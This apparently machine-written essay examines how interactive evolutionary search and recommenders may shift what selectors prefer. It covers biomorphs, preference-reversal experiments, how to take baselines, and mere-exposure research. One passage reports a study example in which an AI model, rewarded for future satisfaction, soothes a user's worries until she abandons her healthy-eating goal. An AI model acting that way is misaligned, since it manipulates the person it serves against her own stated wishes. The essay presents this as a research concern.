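# How repeated selection among machine-generated candidates can change what people prefer

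## The selection loop and the assumption that the selector stays the same

Interactive evolution is a way of searching for a picture, sound or design when nobody can specify in advance what would make a good one. A program produces a batch of variants, a person picks the ones they like, and the program alters those picks to make the next batch. For example, someone might look at twenty pictures, click one, get twenty variations on it, and continue for fifteen rounds until they find one they want to keep. Their taste may have changed as they looked at and chose among the program's pictures, so they might not have liked the final picture in the first round. The usual account of the method implies that they would have, because their taste steered the search.

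The same cycle occurs outside computer art. A recommender (a program that picks songs, videos or products for someone) bases its picks on earlier clicks, and people who use an image model often ask for variations on the output they liked best. In each case, the *selector* is the person whose choices decide which options survive or are varied further. A *candidate* is an option the machine shows the selector, and the *generator* is the program that makes the candidates. A *generation* is one round, in which the selector judges a batch of candidates and the generator uses those judgements to produce the next batch. The *selection loop* is the repeating cycle in which the selector's choices shape the next candidates, which may in turn shape later choices.

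### How the loop runs

In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the zoologist Richard Dawkins described the program that began this line of work. Its candidates, which he called biomorphs, are branching line drawings, each determined by nine whole numbers, or "genes". One gene sets how many times the lines branch, and the others affect features such as angles and lengths. To make a child, the generator copies the parent's genes, adds or subtracts 1 at a single gene, and draws the result, so any parent has 18 possible children. The selector picks one of the children shown on the screen to be the parent of the next set, and the process repeats for as long as the selector likes.

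Each step changes very little, but the changes add up. One of Dawkins's searches went from a single dot to an insect-like shape with eight legs in 29 generations. With genes running from −9 to +9, there are 19⁹ possible biomorphs, or about 320 billion, though Dawkins puts the number at half a trillion. A selector who sees one litter at a time sees only a very small fraction of them.

In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, the computer artist Karl Sims (1991) bred formulas instead of fixed lists of numbers. Each picture comes from an expression in the programming language Lisp that computes a colour for every pixel. A mutation can adjust a number in the expression, swap one function for another or add a new piece, so the range of possible pictures has no fixed limit. Sims showed 20 to 40 candidates at a time and let the selector choose one or two as parents. If there were two, the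 generator could mix their expressions. Interesting images often took at least 10 to 40 generations. Before the selector saw the candidates, the generator removed expressions that would take too long to draw, so some pictures were eliminated for reasons unrelated to taste. In a later installation, *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993), visitors chose the surviving pictures by where they stood.

Dorin (2013) points out in *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art* that random mutation and mixing determine which forms a selector can consider. The selector's whims may then lead down a winding path, and the selector may or may not have the desired result in mind beforehand.

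The general theory of the loop comes from Hideyuki Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001), a survey of about 250 papers on uses ranging from graphics and music to fitting hearing aids. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores its candidates with a formula called a fitness function. In the interactive version, as Takagi defines it, a human user scores them instead. In Takagi's model, the generator's settings form a parameter space, and the impressions that candidates leave on the selector form a psychological space, which also contains the selector's target. The selector scores each candidate by how far its impression is from the target, and the algorithm uses the scores to search the parameter space. The search only has to reach the right area, because people cannot tell very similar outputs apart.

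Newer generators fit into the same loop. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small steps, and makes offspring by interpolating between the noise sequences used to generate two parent images. The person still looks at the images and picks among them, as with the biomorphs.

### Stationary preferences

Takagi's picture works best if the target stays fixed. Under the assumption of *stationary preferences*, the selector would judge the same candidate the same way at any point in the search, apart from random error. Takagi writes that both the target and the selector's sense of distance from it fluctuate over time, and he cites simulations in which evolutionary search coped well with fluctuations measured in people. He also notes that selectors score relative to the current generation, so the same candidate may get different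 scores early and late in the search. He treats both effects as noise. That is reasonable if the scores scatter around a fixed centre, but a steady change in the selector's taste would look much the same in the scores.

A little notation shows what hangs on the assumption. Let A be a candidate from the first generation and F the final favourite. Write then(X) for how much the selector would have liked candidate X at the start and now(X) for how much they like it at the end, random error aside. The rise in satisfaction over the search splits into two parts:

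now(F) − then(A) = [then(F) − then(A)] + [now(F) − then(F)]

The first bracket measures how much better the final candidate suits the selector's original taste. The second measures how far that taste has shifted in the candidate's favour. Suppose a selector gave A 3 out of 10 at the start and now gives F a 9. Those scores alone don't show how much of the six-point gain came from each source. If the selector would have given F an 8 at the start, five points came from finding a better candidate and one from the change in taste. If the selector would have given it a 4, one point came from finding a better candidate and five from the change in taste.

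Assuming stationarity sets the second bracket to zero. The whole gain can then be attributed to the search getting closer to the selector's taste, and the selector's satisfaction can be treated as evidence that the loop worked. Without that assumption, agreement at the end can arise because the candidates moved toward the selector's taste, because the taste moved toward the candidates, or both. Telling these apart requires then(F), which nobody collected because F did not exist yet. Then(F) may not even have had a settled value if people often form preferences while answering rather than retrieve them from a stored ranking. Psychologists call these constructed preferences.

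Writers on the method seldom state the assumption. Bullock (2006) says that the biomorph drawings evolve to reflect the user's taste, which doesn't allow for the taste having changed. Sims is more careful, describing his system as either a help to creative exploration or something that tries to "learn" a person's aesthetics. He also observes that some selectors have a goal in mind while others just follow whatever looks interesting. Those without a goal may have no target at the start for the final picture to match.

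Researchers also make this assumption when they test these algorithms. Pei and Takagi (2018) explain in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* that real people are not consistent enough for repeatable statistical comparisons, so researchers often substitute a simulated selector. Their example scores each candidate by its height on a landscape of four overlapping bell-shaped hills over the parameter space, then groups the scores into a few levels to imitate coarse human ratings. The landscape is fixed, because no term in its formula depends on time or on what the simulated selector has already seen. Doing very well on such a test therefore doesn't show how an algorithm behaves with a selector who changes. Pei and Takagi also suggest training a model of the real selector on the early generations and having it judge the later ones, to save the person effort. If the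 person's taste would have changed by then, the model still applies the earlier taste.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, faces the same difficulty. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to keep her eating healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than urging good habits on her. She ends up eating badly and truly content. The final Alice would say the assistant did well, though the initial Alice might be horrified. Alice's assistant gains by changing her, whereas Dawkins's biomorph generator mutates at random and gains nothing, so any shift in his preferences would have had to come from looking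 at the biomorphs and choosing among them. In both cases, though, an observer who sees only the contented person at the end cannot tell whether the process changed what that person wanted. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if satisfied preferences are the only test, nobody can distinguish a system that respected people's agency from one that shaped what they came to want.

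A change in taste is not always a fault to correct. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which criticises "the stationarity assumption", warns of the opposite failure, in which a system holds people to their past preferences and falls increasingly out of step with the world around them.

### Five things that look alike in a record of choices

Dawkins's own search shows how hard it is to interpret such a history. He had hoped for weeping willows, cedars, poplars, seaweeds and perhaps deer antlers. At some point, he could not remember when, he realised that something like an insect was possible. From then on he bred from whichever child looked most like one, so the standard behind his choices changed partway through. His taste may have changed, or he may have been ready to delight in an insect from the first click if one had been there. Dawkins says nothing had prepared him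 for what appeared, which perhaps favours the second explanation, but it is too late to test this by showing him an insect at generation 1. The outcome of a search also depends on much besides what the selector wants. After losing the insects' genes, Dawkins tried to breed them again, this time with a definite target and printed pictures of every stage. The hunt was still long and tedious, and he never learned whether the creatures he finally got were the same ones.

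In a hypothetical example, a designer uses a program to breed a pattern for a book jacket. For the first five generations she picks pale, sparse patterns. By generation 15 she is picking dense red ones, and she stops on one of those. The program has saved a list of the patterns she picked.

One explanation of the list is preference drift, a lasting and systematic change in how she would judge the same candidates. In generation 3 she chose a pale pattern over a dense red one. On this explanation, she would choose the red one if offered the same pair now, and again next week. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses "drift" more narrowly, listing it alongside adaptation, learning, reflection and volition as ways preferences change. Here the term covers a lasting change from any cause, so the designer has drifted if she has come to like red after ten generations of it, and also if she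 has thought it over and decided that a pale jacket would go unnoticed on a shop table.

Or perhaps no good dense red pattern appeared until generation 9, and she would have chosen one in generation 1 if it had been on the screen. Her ranking of patterns would then have stayed the same while the available patterns changed. McCormack and Lomas (2020), in *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics*, mention that selectors often have a poor grasp of what the generator can produce, which makes their judgements inconsistent. A list of winners isn't enough to check this explanation, but if the program had also kept the losers, someone could at least look up whether dense red had been available earlier.

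Retest noise is the variation in a person's judgments of the same item when nothing relevant has changed. Suppose the selector finds a pale pattern and a red one about equally good in generation 6 and happens to click the red. A minute later she might have clicked the pale one. Such differences tend to average out in a questionnaire, but in a loop with a single parent, every later pattern descends from the red one. From then on, she may be choosing red patterns because those are the ones she is shown.

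Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how often people reverse themselves in a quite different task, choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to stop people remembering them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed about 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often for pairs with harder trade-offs. These rates will not carry over to pictures, but close calls probably flip most there too. Some of the instability did not look like noise. Simple models that the researchers fitted to each session's answers agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which stable preferences with random slips would not produce.

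In a smaller check on pictures, Lomas re-sorted 100 images of his own computer art from his paper with McCormack. Without seeing his earlier labels, such as "brain", "worms" and "balloon", he chose the same ones 97% of the time. The check did not cover his scores for how much he liked each picture, which he gave over several weeks while they were guiding the next batches.

Fatigue can look like a change in preference, and it is the confound that people who build these systems worry about most. Takagi puts the normal limit at 10 or 20 generations before fatigue stops the search, and Pei and Takagi still call fatigue the main issue seventeen years later. On this explanation, the designer has stopped comparing carefully by generation 13 and clicks whatever is most noticeable, which is red. After a night's sleep she would go back to the pale ones. Her stopping at generation 15 proves little,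 because the process ends when the user is either satisfied or out of patience, as McCormack and Lomas note.

Last, she may want a change. After eleven generations of pale patterns, she picks a red one because it differs from everything around it. If the grid were full of red patterns, she would pick a pale one. Her liking for variety has not changed, though someone who looked only at the colours would think her taste had reversed. Sims's second kind of selector, who follows whatever looks interesting, could conduct a whole search this way.

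Several of these can happen in one search. The designer might click red by accident in generation 6, see a really good red in generation 9, and be fond of red by generation 15. Asking her about it afterwards is of limited help, because she can only judge the pale patterns by the taste she has at the end of the search.

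## Recording what the selector wants before the search begins

If the designer with the book jacket had judged some dense red patterns before her search, she could compare her final enthusiasm with that earlier judgement. Such a record is a *baseline*. It can contain her judgements of patterns that resemble the final favourite, F, or a description of what she wants that someone could later compare with F. It can't contain then(F), her original liking for F itself. Either kind of record would help to distinguish finding a better pattern from a change in her taste.

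Recording what the selector wants assumes that she has a preference to record. Fifty years of experiments on decisions suggest that people often have no definite preference, and that what they report depends on how someone asks.

### One pair of bets, two answers

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) is the classic demonstration. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. They called the safer kind the P bet, for probability, and the riskier kind the $ bet. In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play, though nobody actually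 gambled. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

Someone who would rather play the P bet should ask more money for it than for the $ bet, but most of these students asked less. They chose the P bet about half the time, and 127 of the 173 (73%) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite contradiction was rare, as 83% of the students never priced the P bet higher in a pair where they had chosen the $ bet. The students had described the preferences they later contradicted as just as strong as the ones they stuck to, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

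Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest this happens because the two questions make people process the bets differently. To name a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not far enough. When choosing between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare odds with odds and losses with losses. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The more the $ bet's prize exceeded the P bet's, the more people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but the difference in prizes did not predict which bet they chose (−0.03). The difference in possible losses strongly predicted choices (0.82) but not prices.

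Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Suppose a student truly prefers the P bet with probability p, and sometimes makes mistakes, at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. We can then calculate p(1 − p) from how often each combination of answers occurs. It can't exceed 0.25 for any probability p, but the three experiments gave 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270. The third experiment also made mistakes less likely. Its 14 students played for real money and answered each question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third time. Six of them still priced the $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet, and five sometimes did.

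An experimenter tried to argue 11 of these students out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing how someone could keep trading the bets with them and take some of their points each round, and two refused to change anything. One student said his valuation of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

Picking a picture from a grid involves comparing it with the others, while scoring a single picture is closer to estimating its value. If a designer's baseline consists of scores and her final judgement is a pick, the two may disagree even though her taste has not changed. A similar mismatch appeared with chatbots in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where people talked with four language models side by side, then ranked and scored them. A person's top-ranked model also had their highest score only 68.8%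 of the time, although they gave both judgements in the same sitting. The models that people turned to first or wrote to most matched the favourite they named only about 30 to 39% of the time. The baseline therefore has to use the same question as the final judgement, and a log of clicks is a poor substitute for either answer.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer. He opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire, at least for decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

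One of Slovic's examples compares two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for saving more lives. Slovic interprets this as evidence that, when choosing, people give extra weight to whichever attribute seems most important. By the same reasoning, a designer who thinks colour matters most might give it more weight when picking patterns than when scoring them.

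### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives a reason not to trust a selector's choices just because they are consistent with one another. In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether one of their answers would lead to a real purchase.

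The digits affected the stated values of all six products, although they should have been irrelevant. The fifth of the class with the highest digits would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. For the chocolates, the averages were about $21 and $10. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students seemed to know how they ranked the products, but not how much any product was worth to them.

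In Ariely and colleagues' account, someone might find any price from $5 to $30 acceptable for the ordinary wine. If the first question is whether they would pay $25, that range doesn't settle the answer, and something incidental may lead them to say yes. They then have to value the ordinary wine at $25 or more, and the better wine higher still. Because later answers fit the first one, an observer sees orderly values that seem to have been there all along.

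In a second experiment, the researchers let people sample something before valuing it. They played an unpleasant 30-second tone to 132 people, mostly students, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. Everyone then stated, nine times, the least they would accept to hear the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 59.6 cents among people asked about 50 cents, 39.8 among those asked about 10 cents, and 43.9 among those given no price. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, argues that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

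Applying these results to a selection loop is an inference, because the experiments didn't involve breeding pictures. But a selector's first pick could work like the answer about $25. If two patterns in generation 1 are both acceptable and she takes the pale one, "I like pale patterns" could become a precedent for generation 2. Her later consistency would then not be evidence that she preferred pale patterns before she began. The stable ordering of the products gives some reason to think that baselines built on comparisons could work, although ranking two abstract patterns is much harder than ranking a better wine above an ordinary one.

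### What practice might reveal

The economist Charles Plott proposed a rival view, the *discovered preference hypothesis*, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under this hypothesis, people have stable tastes but need practice to find out what they are, so confused early answers are poor measurements of tastes that already exist.

According to Slovic, Plott and David Grether ran experiments in 1979 designed to discredit the psychologists' results. The experiments addressed thirteen possible objections, and the preference reversals still appeared. In *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott concedes that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice. He says economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

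His best evidence comes from experiments in which the reversals eventually disappeared. Slovic cites two, from 1990 and 1994, both in markets where people repeated their decisions, got feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. Familiarity with gambling was not enough to eliminate the reversals, since Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), found them among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino too. For one typical pair of bets, Slovic reports, 87% of the patrons who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet. It's also not clear that the markets uncovered anyone's taste, because people who lose money by contradicting themselves may simply learn to stop doing it.

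Both views predict that people answer more consistently after making many selections, so greater consistency can't show which view is right. But if practice reveals a taste the designer already had, she should come to want much the same kind of jacket whether her first screen showed mostly pale patterns or mostly red ones, and her scores should come to agree with her picks. If she builds the preference as she selects, her later standards should still depend on what that first screen showed.

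The tone experiment comes close to testing this, because the researchers assigned the starting price at random and people then heard the tone repeatedly. Ariely and colleagues report that experience did not reduce the starting price's influence. Nine decisions give people little practice, but many interactive searches involve hardly more. A selection loop also doesn't penalize inconsistency, and it gives little feedback beyond the next batch of candidates. For a single search, this evidence makes it seem safer to assume that people construct their preferences as they choose. Someone who uses the same generator professionally for years may be closer to Plott's description.

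The disagreement affects when to take a baseline. If Plott is right, a selector's first answers are the worst ones to use, and a beginner whose judgements change may only be discovering what she already liked. Some practice before the baseline would help, but practising on the generator's own candidates exposes her to the influence the baseline is meant to reveal. Practising on other material may teach her little about what she wants from this generator.

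### How well written wishes hold up

Interpreting a change in people's stated wishes during a search also requires knowing how much those wishes change without a search. The closest evidence again comes from PRISM-X. In late 2023, participants in the original PRISM study wrote a few sentences describing how they wanted an AI model to behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them reread their text and said whether it still represented their preferences, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did. Their use of language models had grown in the meantime, with the share who used them daily rising from 5.3% to 32.3%.

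That figure probably overstates the stability. People saw their old answer before judging it, and agreeing with a sensible-sounding answer of one's own is easier than writing it again from scratch. When Kirk and colleagues invited them to edit the text until it reflected their current preferences, 46.8% changed something. The average edit was 121 characters, about a sentence, and some edits only tidied the wording. The researchers also sorted the preferences in the texts into 20 themes. Only one, a wish for personalised guidance, became significantly more common (from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants). But the later texts began as copies of the earlier ones, so most of their content would match anyway. Participants had also spent much of the session chatting with four models before they were asked, which may have influenced their answers.

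Even if the wishes are that stable, they are useful as a baseline only if they are connected to what people pick, and the evidence for that connection is discouraging. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed the original PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them, such as being factual, creative or safe. The same people then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The researchers compared answers to the same request to remove differences in what people had asked for.

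Chen and colleagues found that the length of an answer, which the survey had never mentioned, influenced its score most. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others got about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale. They represented the seven qualities with measures that a computer could calculate from the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not detectably give more weight to its measure when scoring answers.

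The researchers did find some connection when they used other participants' impressions of the models. People who gave a quality relatively high importance tended to favour answers from the models that others had found strong on it. So what people say they want seems to bear some relation to what they choose, though at the level of general impressions. Specific complaints were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones.

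Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A model of what people in general prefer got 65.8% of the pairs right. Adding the person's stated priorities, in any of four ways, changed this by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, with no detectable improvement. Participants' free-text wishes, the kind of text that 92% of the returning group endorsed, added 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. Specific feedback from a person's other conversations added 0.13 points. The study covers short answers from 2023 models, and results for pictures may differ, but it suggests that a written baseline can remain true while the choices it is supposed to describe change. If the designer writes "striking but elegant" before her search, she could sincerely endorse those words both when she favors a pale jacket at the start and when she favors a dense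 red one at the end.

### Taking the baseline twice

The baseline can consist of ratings, paired comparisons or written criteria. The selector should give her answers twice before the search, so that the difference between the two sets shows how much they vary even without a search. She may remember her first answers if the second session follows within minutes, so a sensible gap is about as long as the one between the last baseline and the final test.

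Ratings cover many items quickly and show how much the selector likes each one. They can also detect a general rise in liking that leaves the order unchanged. But scores shift with the surrounding candidates, as Takagi noted, and the social security experiment suggests that their absolute level can be close to arbitrary. PRISM had people place a marker between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and hid the underlying numbers so that the numbers would not act as anchors.

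Retest noise is simple to estimate from two sets of ratings. Suppose the designer rates 16 red and 16 pale patterns out of 10, then rates them all again two days later, and the differences between her two scores have a standard deviation of 1.4. If each score contains an independent random error of the same typical size, that size is 1.4/√2, or about 1 point. Noise alone would then move a single pattern's score by more than 2.7 points only about one time in twenty. The average of the 16 red patterns varies less because errors partly cancel, so a shift of 0.7 would be unusual. A good mood could lift every score, though, so the ratings after the search should be used to check whether the red patterns gained more than the pale ones. A difference of more than about 1 point between the two average gains would be unusual from noise alone.

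A model trained on a few sessions' worth of baseline ratings is unlikely to succeed in estimating then(F) itself, and would mostly predict what people in general like. Chen and colleagues found that people did differ lastingly in how much they rewarded features such as length. But when they split each person's conversations, typically six in all, into two halves and estimated the person's weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In PRISM-X, a model tuned to each individual's past ratings scored just 1.5 points out of 100 higher than one tuned on everybody's.

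Paired comparisons are closer to what a selector does in the loop, and they avoid the problem of a shifting scale. They take longer, since 20 patterns make 190 possible pairs, and they can't show that she has come to like both members of a pair more. If Slovic is right about choice, they also exaggerate the weight of the attribute she considers most important.

Random flips go in each direction about equally often, whatever her taste, which helps in detecting drift. If she would pick the pale pattern from a given pair with probability q on any occasion, she is as likely to switch from pale to red as from red to pale, because both have probability q(1 − q). Suppose she judges 40 pairs in each session. Between the two baselines, her choice flips on eight pairs, four in each direction. After the search, 14 pairs flip, 13 of them towards red. Noise at a constant level would hardly ever produce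 that imbalance. Fatigue might, because a tired person slips more often and the extra slips mostly go against her earlier preference, so the final test should wait until she has rested.

Unlike the other methods, written criteria can apply to F even if the selector had seen nothing like it when she wrote them. They work better when they name things a stranger could check, such as "no more than three colours". She should write the second version before rereading the first, which the PRISM-X participants did not do. It also helps if someone else judges F against the criteria, because the selector's new taste will affect how she interprets them. People may revise their criteria once they start judging outputs, a process called *criteria drift*, so she should keep the original and any later versions.

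The selector should rate and compare items that the search cannot alter, so that she can judge the same set again later. The set should also cover a wide range of what the generator can make, because rating only pale patterns doesn't show how much she likes red ones. But seeing a wide range also teaches her what is possible. If Dawkins had rated an insect-like biomorph before his first click, he would have had a record of how much he liked such shapes at the start, but he might also have started hunting for insects in generation 1.

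Asking about a preference can create one even without a surprise of that kind, as the question about the social security digits did. Leaving example answers and suggested values out of the questions helps, as does shuffling the order of the items. With many selectors, a researcher can give the baseline questions to a random half and check whether their searches end differently from the others'. A single selector allows no such comparison, and her baseline may record a preference she formed while answering.

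## Predicting what repeated exposure does to liking

The designer with the book jacket sees 32 patterns when she rates them before her search, and seeing something often enough can change how much a person likes it. Psychologists call this the *mere-exposure effect*, a change in liking caused by repeated encounters alone, without any reward or new information. It's the simplest way for a selection loop to shift someone's taste, because the selector only has to keep looking. But the effect depends heavily on what people look at, appearing readily with meaningless symbols and hardly at all with paintings. Most experiments also repeat the same item, whereas a search mostly shows new items that resemble the old ones.

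### Nonsense words, invented characters and yearbook photographs

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that seeing something repeatedly is enough to make people like it better. He began with correlations. "Good" appeared about five times as often as "bad" in a count of printed English, and high-school students tended to prefer trees, fruits and vegetables with more common names. But Zajonc admitted that liking could also lead to exposure, since people may grow many roses because they like them, so he went on to vary the exposure himself.

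In Robert Zajonc's first experiment on repeated exposure, 72 people learned to pronounce twelve nonsense words that he passed off as Turkish. Two of the words appeared 25 times each, two 10 times, two 5 times, two twice, two once and two never. Each showing lasted about two seconds. People then guessed on a seven-point scale whether each word meant something good or bad. The frequently shown words differed from person to person, so they couldn't get better ratings merely because they sounded pleasant. Each of the twelve words got a better average rating from people who had seen it at least five times than from people who had seen it at most twice.

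Practice at saying the words might have explained this, so Zajonc repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters that people only looked at. The result held for 11 of the 12 characters. Neither experiment measured liking, so he also showed students yearbook photographs of graduating men and asked how much they might like each man. More showings raised the ratings of 9 of the 12 faces, and the overall effect was much larger than would be expected by chance.

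For the words and characters, ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to two added about as much as going from five to ten. Zajonc uses this to explain why two other researchers found no effect with ordinary English words: ten more encounters add little when someone has already seen a word a thousand times. By the same reasoning, another evening with a generator should change someone who has used it for years less than it would change a beginner.

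Zajonc took no ratings beforehand, partly because rating an item means seeing it once more, and with a logarithmic effect, early showings change liking most. The designer's two baseline sessions could therefore make her like the patterns in them more before the search begins. If she sees the red and the pale patterns equally often, and they were equally new to her, this should affect both groups about equally and largely cancel when she compares them.

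### Where the curve turns

Bornstein's 1989 review combined 208 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. The effect was strongest for unfamiliar things that people saw briefly, and usually peaked within 10 to 20 showings. It was weaker for drawings and paintings.

Montoya and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the literature by fitting 268 curves to data from 81 articles. Overall, liking rose and then fell, in an inverted U. They found this shape for visual material but not for sounds. In the simplest version, liking after n showings is

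L(n) = L(0) + bn − cn²

where b sets how fast liking rises at first and c how strongly repetition counts against it later. The peak comes at n = b/2c. To take made-up numbers, if b is 0.06 and c is 0.002, liking peaks after 15 showings, 0.45 points above where it started, and is back at its starting level after 30. Someone who measured it only at 0 and 30 would conclude that nothing had happened.

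The number of showings at which liking peaks varies. In *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences*, a psychology dissertation at Duke University, Smith (2025) used estimates from Montoya and colleagues to plan an experiment with Chinese characters, and expected liking for them to keep growing up to about 20 showings. Liking for a more complex picture might take more showings to decline, or it might never increase at all.

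### Ease and boredom

One explanation for the rise is *processing fluency*, the ease with which someone takes in what they see. A pattern is easier to take in the fifth time than the first. In one version, people mistake this ease for liking, so they should correct for it when they realise they have seen the pattern before. Bornstein found larger effects when people had not consciously noticed the items, which supports this version. In another version, the ease itself feels pleasant, and recognising the pattern need not spoil the pleasure. Neither version explains why liking falls after the peak.

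In 1970 the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed a model that explains this rise and fall in liking by two opposing processes. An unfamiliar thing makes people uncertain or wary, and the first few showings remove this, so liking rises. Boredom also builds up with repetition, and eventually it outweighs the gain. The model predicts that liking will peak earlier for simple patterns, which have less to discover. It also predicts that repeats in quick succession will lower liking sooner, and that a break should restore some of it. Zajonc's data fit the first process. He measured how much nonsense words changed the electrical conductance of people's skin, a sign of arousal, and the response shrank with each showing until it levelled off after seven or eight.

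Suppose the designer likes pale patterns less at the end of an evening than at the start. Fluency would not have lowered her liking, but boredom could have. If she is bored, her taste hasn't lastingly changed, and her liking should recover after a few days away from the patterns.

A selector's clicks might not reveal how her liking is changing. Zajonc describes an experiment by Harrison (1967) that had one group rate how much they liked nonsense words, characters and faces, and measured how much another group explored each one. The correlations between liking and exploration were between −0.60 and −0.69, so the items one group explored most tended to be those the other group liked least. A selector who clicks on whatever looks interesting could therefore leave a family of patterns while her liking for it is still growing.

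What people do while looking at an item may also affect how much they come to like it. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments with letters, pronounceable non-words and abstract images. Liking for the repeated items grew more when people mentally rehearsed them, which the mistaken-ease version of fluency does not readily explain. Someone who keeps the last round's favourite in mind while comparing it with the new batch is doing something similar, so experiments in which people only look may underestimate how much liking grows during a search.

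### Paintings and faces

Paintings are closer than nonsense words to what most selectors look at. Smith describes studies in which Cutting (2003) counted how often French Impressionist paintings appeared in a university library's books. Adults tended to prefer the paintings that were reproduced more often, and how often people recognised a painting did not explain this. Children showed no such preference, which suggests that years of incidental exposure had helped form the adults' taste. But editors may also reproduce better paintings more often, and children may not yet notice what makes them better. Cutting tested the exposure explanation in a lecture course by briefly showing students the rarer paintings more often than the common ones. By the end, the students no longer favoured the common ones.

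Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested whether repeated exposure increases liking for any painting. They repeatedly showed students works by Thomas Kinkade, a popular painter of glowing cottages, which three of the researchers had picked as bad art. The students came to like them less. Their liking for the comparison works, by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais, did not fall in the same way. Perhaps repeated looking lets people see what is in a picture, including its faults. If so, the students' liking changed because they learned more about the paintings, not only because they were exposed to them. They may also have grown bored with the Kinkades sooner. Either explanation suggests that, in a search, candidates with little in them will become less appealing as people see them repeatedly.

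Smith's own experiments found no increase in liking for art after repeated exposure. In one, 87 people each saw 32 of 64 abstract paintings three times, for three seconds each time, then rated all 64. Repeated and new paintings both averaged 2.85 out of 5, and Smith's statistical model gave a probability of more than 99% that any difference was too small to matter.

Smith then kept only the 20 paintings that had gained most from repetition, which should have made an effect easier to find if some paintings really do benefit. Among 82 new people, average liking was 2.97 after three showings and 2.98 for new paintings, so the earlier gains were probably luck. Another 84 people rated how much the same paintings moved them, and three showings lowered the average from 3.19 to 2.96.

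Smith also tested surrealist landscapes made with the image generator DALL·E 2, which most resemble the candidates in a modern selection loop. The 88 people in this experiment rated repeated pictures 3.17 on average and new ones 3.13, a difference that could well be due to chance.

These results cover only three showings, and a check on the method using Chinese characters, the standard material for producing an exposure effect, was inconclusive. The 36 students gave characters they had seen five times an average beauty rating of 3.44, against 3.38 for new characters, and it was unclear from the analysis whether this difference was a real effect. So either repeated exposure does little to change liking for paintings, as both big reviews suggest, or Smith's procedure produces weak effects with any material.

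Personal associations were much more strongly linked to ratings. In three other experiments, people rated abstract paintings that reminded them of something in their own lives nearly a full point more moving, on a five-point scale, than paintings that didn't. This is a correlation, and ratings were not as high when people were required to find a memory for every painting. Still, if a lineage of patterns starts to remind the designer of her grandmother's curtains, that may affect her taste more than the number of patterns she has seen.

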